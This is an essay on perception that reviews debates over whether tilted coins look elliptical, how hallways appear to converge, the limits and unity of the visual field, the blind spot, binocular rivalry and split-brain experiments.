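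Around 1900 several psychologists modelled visual experience on the stereoscope, a parlour toy that shows each eye a slightly different photograph to give an impression of depth. Mach, Wundt and Titchener tended not to say that a tilted circle looks elliptical. They were readier than others to find double images in ordinary seeing, like those a stereoscope produces when the two photographs fail to fuse. Titchener thought that people see two tips on their cigars when they hold their eyes still, but that most don't notice. William James, who seems to have preferred to compare vision with pictures, more often said that experience has the distortions of a flat picture, such as a tilted circle looking elliptical.

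Helmholtz is an exception, since he favoured the stereoscope and still reported the distortions. Another is Xunzi, who wrote in China in the third century BCE that from the foot of a mountain the tallest trees appear no bigger than chopsticks. Schwitzgebel quotes him in the blog post *Do Chinese Philosophers Think Tilted Coins Look Elliptical?* Chris Fraser, a specialist who replied to Schwitzgebel, pointed out that the Chinese text has no word for "appear", but he accepted the passage as a remark about how distance affects the look of things. He knew of no other such remark in early Chinese texts, and of no comparison there between seeing and painting.

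This evidence is only suggestive, as Schwitzgebel would agree. He counted nothing, and he chose the texts knowing what he hoped to find. The influence could also run the other way, if people who are struck by how small distant things look use pictures to express it. His work on dreams supports him most strongly, since Americans reported dreaming in black and white when films were mostly black and white.

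### Searching for a true ellipse

Jorge Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone tried to settle the question without asking people how a coin looks. They relied on the idea that similar-looking things are harder to tell apart. As Morales explains in *Philosophy of Perception in the Laboratory*, a red book is harder to find among orange books than among green ones. In *Sustained representation of perspectival shape* (2020), people saw two coins and picked out the one that was really elliptical as fast as they could. The other coin was round, and either faced the viewer or was tilted so that its outline matched the ellipse.

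People took longer to answer when the round coin was tilted. This happened in all nine experiments, including ones with moving coins, squares and trapezoids, and real wooden coins on a table. In one version, people had to look for a second before they could answer. The researchers concluded that a tilted coin still looks elliptical in some respect even after the viewer has seen that it is round.

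Burge and Burge (2022) replied in *Shape, perspective, and what is and is not perceived* that the experiments do not show this. They calculated from the published data how often people chose correctly. The table gives the figures for five of the nine experiments.

| Experiment | Round coin tilted | Round coin facing the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: still images | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 5: moving images | 91.9% | 98.2% |
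| 6: moving images, delayed answer | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| 8: wooden coins | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| 9: wooden coins, viewer's head moving | 97.2% | 98.4% |

The original paper gave only the average accuracy across the two conditions and inferred that people weren't confused at all about the real shapes. But people made more mistakes with the tilted coin in every experiment, and the experiments with the largest differences in speed also had the largest differences in accuracy.

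The strongest objection is that the two conditions give people different information. When both coins face the viewer, people can answer from the outlines alone. When the outlines match, they have to use shading, highlights and the visible rim of the tilted coin. These weaker clues make answers slower and less accurate, whether or not the tilted coin looks elliptical. The experimenters could not have removed this difference, because two coins with the same outline and no other clues would be impossible to tell apart.

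Morales and Firestone, in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*, replied that they would expect the extra mistakes, because if tilted coins look more like ellipses, people in a hurry will choose them more often. They added that a visible rim is another difference between the coins, so it should make the choice easier. As for weak clues, the wooden coins stayed in full view for nearly half an hour, and people could all name the shapes perfectly when they were not timed. In a tenth experiment, they placed the coins at the distance where the two eyes together judge shape best, and the delay remained.

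That makes it unlikely that people were simply struggling to see the coins. It doesn't quite remove the objection, because people can answer perfectly using a clue and still take longer to use it than an outline.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Burge and Burge distinguish perceiving a shape from merely sensing it. They hold that we perceive a plate's real shape and tilt, while the visual system registers the shape of its image on the retina. They object to adding a "perspectival shape" between the plate and the eye, but they accept that we are commonly aware of an elliptical shape when we look at a tilted plate. Morales and Firestone reply that they never proposed an extra entity, and that they were arguing against anyone who, like Schwitzgebel, finds a tilted coin "not elliptical at all, in any sense".

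*(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search* (Henke and Weksler 2023) defends Schwitzgebel's report. Before a person attends to anything in a search, her visual system has already picked out likely candidates. Someone looking for a green T among 21 letters, seven of them green, has in effect only seven to search. If early vision selects coins by outline, it picks out the tilted coin but not the one facing the viewer, so people sometimes have to check the wrong coin first. All of this could happen without the outline entering experience. Jonathan Cohen made a similar point in a comment on Morales's article, that a reaction time covers every step between the eye and the finger, so we can't tell from it which step caused the delay.

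As a test, Henke and Weksler suggest flashing tilted coins so briefly that people don't notice them. If such coins caused no delay, this would favour the view that the delay depends on how the coin looks.

Whichever way that came out, the experiments would not bring back sense-data. At most they show that a tilted coin and an ellipse look alike in some respect, which Ryle left unexplained. Weksler's *Retinal images and object files* describes an influential view on which the elliptical appearance is a property the coin itself has in relation to a viewer at a given place. On this view, the elliptical appearance is as much a part of the world as the coin's distance, and we don't need an image to see it.

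### A hallway that narrows

Hatfield thinks this last proposal fails for size, and his objection leads him to a different account of visual space. Noë had argued that distant things look smaller because a smaller patch would cover them on a plane at a fixed distance. But a toy car held up so that it exactly covers a real car down the street doesn't look the same size as the real one. How large a thing looks depends on both its visual angle and how far away it looks. If we always saw distances correctly, a man at the end of a hallway would look exactly as tall as he does close by, and the laws of optics would allow this.

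Distant objects look a little smaller than they are. Carl Granrud asked people to match the apparent size of objects, ignoring what they knew about them. Their matches were about 10 per cent too small at 16 to 20 feet and about 20 per cent too small at 200 feet. Hatfield infers that we see objects in the right direction but closer than they are, and that the error grows with distance. Each point on the parallel walls of a hallway therefore appears nearer along its own line of sight, and the walls seem to converge.

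He uses two rulers to show that this convergence is much weaker than in a perspective drawing. An observer stands in a hallway about a yard back from a doorway, lines one ruler up with the door frame, and points the other along the line where the wall meets the floor, as that line looks to the observer. The rulers should meet at 80° to 85°. The same angle is about 36° in a perspective drawing of a hallway and 90° in the building. So on his account, the space we experience is much closer to the real layout than to a picture of it.

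A simple rule keeps directions true and straight lines straight, as Hatfield's account requires. It resembles one that Alberta Gilinsky proposed in 1951. For something of width *w* at a distance *z*,

apparent distance = zD / (z + D)

apparent width = wD / (z + D)

where *D* is the distance at which the walls would seem to meet. If *D* is 18 metres, a doorway 2 metres wide and 6 metres away looks 1.5 metres wide and 4.5 metres away. When *D* is enormous, things look the way they are laid out. When it is tiny, everything lands on a surface just in front of the eye, which is Hume's painted plane. The flat image and the physical layout are the two ends of one scale.

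Hatfield's evidence is inconsistent about where we are on that scale. For someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the floor and 0.9 metres from the wall, the rulers imply that *D* is between about 9 and 18 metres. A person 6 metres away should then look 25 to 40 per cent smaller, but Granrud's figure for that distance is 10 per cent. To fit it, the rulers would have to meet at about 88°, and no single value of *D* fits both of Granrud's figures. Either people's matches include some knowledge of real size despite the instructions, or the rulers are too crude, or experienced space doesn't follow one rule. Hatfield leaves the amount of contraction to experiment, and notes that studies using other methods have found shrinkage of more than half.

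With any of these values, Hatfield can reject step 2 of the coin argument and still take people's descriptions seriously. He holds that we see the hallway itself, through an experience that presents it as narrowing. The experience isn't narrow, and we don't look at it. Someone who says that the hallway narrows as it recedes is right if she is describing how it looks rather than the building's shape.

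He does not discuss the disputed coin, but the rule implies that a coin lying on a desk half a metre away should look round to within about 5 per cent, which fits Schwitzgebel's claim that it looks round. A stadium seen from an aeroplane should look nearly as flattened as it would in a photograph. Price had similarly suggested in 1932 that we experience near things in their true shapes and distant things as progressively flatter.

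## The edges and the unity of the visual field

Hatfield's rulers measure how one hallway looks, but people also describe their view as a whole. They say that it ends somewhere on each side and that everything in it belongs to one scene. Someone who believes in a flat inner image can say these reports are true because there is a single image with edges. Without such an image, it is harder to say what would make them true.

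### Where the view stops

The two eyes' measured fields together span roughly 214° from left to right and 150° from top to bottom. The fields overlap in the middle 120°, which includes both blind spots, and only one eye covers the outermost 47° on each side. A person who looks straight ahead, stretches her arms out sideways and wiggles her fingers can usually see the movement even when her hands are slightly behind her shoulders.

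If she moves her hands further back, the fingers disappear, but no line marks where they went. Ludwig Wittgenstein used this feature of vision in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). He wrote that the eye is not in the visual field, and that nothing in the field lets anyone infer that an eye sees it. He drew an egg-shaped outline with an eye inside one end and said that the field does not have this form. He was mainly writing about the self, which he thought was likewise a limit of the world and not a thing in it. He also wrote that our visual field has no limits. Perimetry does measure limits, but his remark is a fair description of experience, since nobody sees both sides of the border.

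In Mach's drawing, his brow, nose and moustache frame the room, but they are also things that he saw. Nothing about how a nose looks at the side of the view shows that it belongs to the person looking, so the drawing is not a counterexample.

McGinn, in *Knowledge of One's Visual Field*, asks how people know that their view has limits. He thinks they can't see the limits, because they would have to see what lies beyond them, and can't introspect them, because introspection reveals experiences but not where they end. He also denies that people infer the limits, since anyone can meet them directly by moving a hand to the side. He concludes that knowledge of these limits is a kind that the traditional lists leave out.

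McGinn dismisses inference too quickly. The woman with outstretched arms notices that she no longer sees her fingers, though she still feels them moving, and infers that they are out of view. Experimenters map the blind spot by similar reasoning. If people knew the extent of their view directly, the people Koenderink and colleagues questioned should have agreed about it far more than they did. But people seem to know, without any test, that there is more around them than they currently see, and this part of McGinn's puzzle remains.

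### A cone of space

Michael Martin gave an influential account of this awareness in his 1992 essay "Sight and Touch". For Martin, the visual field is a cone of ordinary space that spreads out from the eyes, not an image or an array of sensations. The cone contains every place where a person could see something without moving.

Wilson (2023), in *The Auditory Field*, distinguishes this cone from the space that a person sees into at a given moment. If a bus stops in front of her, that space ends at the bus. The cone does not shrink, because she would see things in the street behind the bus if it were not in the way. The cone depends only on her eyes and where they point, so it keeps its shape whatever she looks at. Martin's followers call such constant features the structure of experience, to distinguish them from the objects that a person experiences.

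Matthew Soteriou, one of these followers, says that we experience the limits of the cone as limits on our seeing, and so have a sense that there is more to see beyond them. A painting's frame, by contrast, is the edge of something we see.

In *Seeing empty space* (2009), Louise Richardson uses Martin's account to explain how we can see that a place is empty. When a person looks at two bookends with nothing between them, she seems to see the gap as well as the bookends. Richardson says this is because the gap seems to the person to be a place where she would see a visible object if one were there. The space behind her head does not seem that way, so she does not see it as empty. Martin's own example was the hole in a Polo mint. Soteriou extends the idea to silence, which he describes as a stretch of time in which a person is aware that she could hear sounds but hears none.

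Laura Gow objects that, if seeing empty space meant experiencing the absence of objects, we should be able to say at once which objects are absent. A driver who finds her parking space empty knows immediately that her car is missing, but most people would struggle to say what is missing from most empty space, such as the space above their heads. This objection is weaker against Richardson's version, because a person can know that she would see anything that appeared in a gap without having any particular thing in mind.

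Clare Mac Cumhaill raises a different objection in *Perceiving Immaterial Paths* (2015). Richardson and Soteriou treat the experience of empty space as awareness of an absence, which depends on the structure of the view. Mac Cumhaill argues that empty space has an appearance of its own. Darkness is comparable, since it is only a lack of light but still looks black. She would keep the term "absence perception" for cases in which the missing thing has no appearance. She accepts the description of a bounded view and argues that it is compatible with her account.

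### Space past the edge

Soteriou and Richardson both hold that awareness of the limits of our view includes awareness of space beyond them. In *Space and perceptual boundaries*, Skrzypulec (2024) agrees that we are aware of this space but denies that vision alone makes us aware of it.

A person could experience the edge of her visual field as the start of something further in two ways. She could be aware of something beyond the edge, but nothing there is visible. Or she could be aware that the edge also belongs to something outside, or coincides with that thing's edge, but this would require fine spatial judgement at the limit of her view, where crowding makes such judgements hard.

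Skrzypulec suspects that the visual field has no boundary. Detail becomes coarser further out, but no place looks like the outermost one, just as the numbers below 1 have a limit but no largest member. A person can't tell just from being aware of such a region whether anything lies outside it.

Skrzypulec thinks that movement does not solve the problem. When a bird flies into view, what a person sees is compatible with the bird having just come into existence there. The same is true of the places that enter her view when she turns her head. To experience those places as having been there all along, she also has to feel her body moving through a space that surrounds it. He thinks that touch and the other bodily senses supply this feeling, and that philosophers have credited it to vision because introspection does not show which sense contributes what. If he is right, someone who says "I can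 see that the room carries on past the edge of my view" is aware of the rest of the room, but wrongly attributes that awareness to vision alone.

Cavedon-Taylor argues that we have this sense of more to see because we expect to see more if we move our eyes, head or body. The expectation that objects will move cannot explain it, for the same reason as with the bird. Mental images cannot explain it either. We can project an imagined bookcase into the room we see, but it is unclear how we could project one outside our view. Cavedon-Taylor holds that the expectation of seeing more if we move is part of visual experience itself, which Skrzypulec denies.

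Interviews with stroke patients who have hemianopia provide some evidence here, although the interviews had a different purpose. The stroke leaves these patients with a new limit to their vision, close to the centre of gaze. If people always felt such limits as limits, the patients should sense that the scene continues past the new one. But those whom Hazelton and colleagues interviewed still took what they saw for the whole scene, so people can have a limit to their vision without feeling it as one. This fits Cavedon-Taylor's account if the patients' expectations about what they will see when they move their eyes date from before the stroke.

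### Does hearing have a field?

Martin thought that vision has a field and touch doesn't, partly because touch doesn't have the same kind of limits. Many philosophers have also denied that hearing has a field. Wilson argues that it does, and his argument helps to clarify what a field is.

Wilson takes three conditions for a sensory field from the literature on vision. The field has limits set by the sense itself, like the sides of the visual cone. It also has limits set by the things a person perceives, such as a bus. Finally, the person can be aware that nothing is present at a place within the field. Hearing meets the second condition, because the most distant sound someone hears sets a horizon. The first seems harder to meet, since we hear sounds from every direction. But Wilson points out that gazelles see almost all the way round and their view is just as spatial as a conical one, so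 a field doesn't need noticeable sides.

Wilson distinguishes between experiencing that nothing is there and having no experience. In his example, an explosion suddenly deafens Beatrice. She sees people shouting, but everything seems silent to her. Charles, who has long been deaf, watches a rock band and hears nothing, but the hall does not seem silent to him, because he has no experience of hearing at all. Beatrice's ears no longer work, so her experience of silence is misleading, but it is still an experience.

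A person with normal hearing can hear a dog on her left and be aware of silence on her right. On this account, a field is a region in which a person can be aware that a place is empty. She can't be aware of this outside the region. The space behind her head, for example, is outside her visual field and looks neither dark nor vacant to her.

### Whether the blind spot is a hole in the field

Philosophers who treat the visual field as a structure can give two answers about the blind spot of someone who closes one eye and holds the other still.

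If the visual field is the space in which she could see things, it has a hole when one of her eyes is shut. At a distance of one metre, the average blind spot hides an oval patch about 11 cm wide and 12 cm high, and the patch is larger further away. The hole is there whether or not she notices it, and perimetry can map it. It closes when she opens the other eye and returns when she shuts that eye again, but she would not describe seeing a hole open or close. Defining the field this way may account well for what she can see, but it is a poor account of how her view is organised for her.

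If the field is instead the region where it *seems* to her that she would see things, it has no hole, because it seems to her that she could see things in the part of the paper in the blind spot as well as in the rest. On Richardson's account, then, the paper already looks to her as if she would see a dot placed there, so she can be wrong about what she can see before she has formed any opinion about her eyes.

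Skrzypulec would instead place the mistake in her beliefs about the structure of the visual field. He holds that an experience is accurate if the objects have the properties they appear to have, and that structure only determines where objects can appear, so it cannot be right or wrong. The disagreement depends on whether "I would see a dot there" is part of how the paper looks or a belief that comes with looking. People who know exactly where their blind spot is still say that the paper looks white there, which suggests that the whiteness, at least, is not just a belief. It is less clear that someone who has just watched the dot disappear still feels that she would see it.

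Wilson's examples do not settle the matter either. People describe a blank patch of paper at the blind spot, much as Beatrice describes silence. Yet the blind spot has never worked, like the ears of someone born deaf, so one might expect no experience there.

### One scene from two eyes

The eyes are about 6 cm apart, so they receive slightly different images. When a person looks at an object, its image falls on the fovea of each eye, and the images of other objects at a similar distance fall on matching places in the two retinas. People see a single object when its two images fall on matching places. The brain uses small mismatches to judge depth, but larger ones can cause double vision.

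A reader can see double images by holding up a finger 30 cm from the face and looking past it at a wall 3 m away. The eyes turn inwards by about 11° to look at the finger but only 1° to look at the wall, so the finger appears as two images about 10° apart. Closing the right eye removes the image on the left. At almost any moment, many of the things in view are too near or too far for the images in the two eyes to match, but people rarely notice double images until somebody shows them how, as Titchener said of the cigar.

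People who say they see one of everything may therefore be seeing double without noticing. Or the brain may discard one of the images, or vision away from the centre may be too coarse to give a definite number of images. The report of a single scene is false only on the first explanation. The finger trick can't show which explanation is correct, because attending to the finger may produce a double image that was not there before.

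The brain cannot always combine the two eyes' images. If an experimenter shows vertical stripes to one eye and horizontal stripes to the same place in the other, people usually see the vertical stripes for a few seconds, then the horizontal ones, often with a shifting patchwork in between, rather than a steady grid. This is called binocular rivalry. While a person sees only the vertical stripes, her other eye is open and receiving a clear picture that she does not report seeing, yet it does not seem to her that the eye has shut. So a person who assumes she sees whatever reaches either eye is wrong about her own vision.

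Her report of one scene can still be true, because even in the patchwork each patch has a place beside the others. She sees a single space in which some regions come from one eye and some from the other.

### Cutting the brain in two

The left and right halves of the visual field go to opposite sides of the brain, with the division running vertically through the point of gaze. Koch notes in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* that people see no line there. The two sides of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres that surgeons have sometimes cut to control severe epilepsy.

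In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found that split-brain patients could name a picture shown on the right. When a picture appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, but their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out the object. After the word "Texas" appeared on his left, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and could not explain why. Sperry and Gazzaniga concluded that each hemisphere had its own awareness. If so, "I saw nothing" was a true report from the hemisphere that could speak.

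Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut, using many trials and an eye tracker. The patients could report, with either hand or in words, that something had appeared anywhere in their view and where it was. They did some tasks better on one side than the other, but how they answered made no difference. They could not tell whether two things on opposite sides were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that perception was divided but consciousness was not. The University of Amsterdam reported the finding in *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017).

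Both sides of the dispute later wrote a joint review. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the early patients may have said "nothing" when they meant that they could not identify what they had seen. It also lists tasks that patients can do across the midline, such as judging whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashing in turn look like one moving dot.

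Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, argue that the 2017 results do not require a single consciousness. Either hemisphere may be able to point roughly with either arm, and deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact may carry information about position. The hemispheres may also cue each other. Patient L.B. could name numbers from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers and admitted that he counted silently until one "stood out". Volz and colleagues criticize Pinto's team for not reporting how long patients took to answer in words, which might have revealed such cueing.

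An experiment by Steven Luck and colleagues has been cited as evidence that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness. The patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was spread across both halves of the visual field than when it was confined to one half, as if two people were searching. People with an intact corpus callosum were no faster when the display was spread out.

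### Confident across the gap

In *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues 2023), a split-brain patient known as DDC saw two shapes for about a tenth of a second and said whether they were the same and how sure he was. He did better than chance when both shapes were on the same side, but no better than chance when they were on opposite sides. Yet he was highly confident in 52 per cent of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21 per cent of the same-side trials, and said he found the opposite-side trials much easier.

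This resembles people's trust in the pattern that fills the blind spot. However, shapes on opposite sides were both 7° from the point of gaze, while one of the shapes on the same side was 21° out, where it was harder to see. DDC may have been right that he had seen each shape well and wrong only in thinking that he could compare them. He could make that mistake about his abilities whether he had one visual field or two.

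In a second experiment, a square or circle appeared on one side, followed after a pause by a question mark or an X. DDC had to say "X" if he saw an X and name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark. When the two symbols were on opposite sides, he was right 81 per cent of the time overall and 69 per cent after a question mark. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the cut destroys automatic comparison but leaves a slower, deliberate kind.

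The evidence for this is limited. If DDC had recognised the question mark and guessed between the two shapes, he would have been right half the time. Each of these trials also required only one simple fact to reach the other hemisphere, such as whether the shape was a square or a circle. Pinto and colleagues accept that cueing could convey about that much, though they think DDC would have noticed himself doing it.

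Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four more patients, mostly with simple bedside tasks such as counting fingers held up to one side. The three whose corpus callosum had been cut completely showed the classic disconnection. The fourth, who had about a centimetre left at the back, showed none, even in tasks involving touch and language. A small connection can evidently be enough for the hemispheres to work together. But he had also had much longer to adapt, since he was tested about six years or more after surgery and the others within three. Pinto also tested his patients many years after surgery, so they may have learned to use connections or cues that newer patients cannot yet use.

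### One field, two, or no definite number

The patients say they feel unchanged after surgery, and they seem ordinary to the people around them. We would expect this if each patient has a single visual field, as Pinto and colleagues believe. On their view, one person experiences both halves but cannot combine all the information in them. The joint review compares this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. It also notes that in people with intact brains, each hemisphere independently tracks moving objects in its own half of the view, and nobody concludes from this that there are two viewers.

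If split-brain patients have two visual fields, as Volz and colleagues believe, the speaking hemisphere's view ends at the midline. A patient who reports seeing the whole scene is then making the same mistake as a stroke patient with hemianopia. Split-brain patients would say that nothing had changed in either case, so that report can't show whether they have one field or two. Being able to say where something appeared on the left is better evidence for one field, unless the speaking hemisphere learned about it from a cue.

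A third possibility is partial unity. Suppose a patient sees a square on the left and a circle on the right while a bell rings. One hemisphere might experience the square together with the bell, and the other the circle together with the same bell, though nothing experiences the square and circle together. It is hard to imagine what this would be like, but that doesn't show it is impossible, since nobody can attend to both sides of such a divide and describe them.

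Thomas Nagel suggested in 1971 that there may be no whole number of minds in such a patient. On that view, the question of how many visual fields she has could have no answer, even if we knew everything about her brain and behaviour. If she says that she sees one scene, she would then be wrong to give a number, but she could still be right about everything she says is in it.

How many people, or conscious subjects, there are is a separate question from how many spaces things appear in. In principle, one person could see a dot on the left and a dot on the right without experiencing them as side by side. The judgements about tilted lines and moving dots bear on the second question because they concern how things on the two sides are related in space. They suggest that the patients keep some single layout even when they cannot compare shapes across it. But a hemisphere might use signals from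 deeper connections to answer correctly about a place that it does not experience.

De Haan and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on speech or movement. A patient would choose freely among four options and show her choice by imagining something, while a scanner recorded each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres often made different choices, it would be hard to maintain that she had one mind. If they always agreed, they might still have found a way to coordinate. Surgeons now rarely cut the whole corpus callosum, so there may be few new patients to test.
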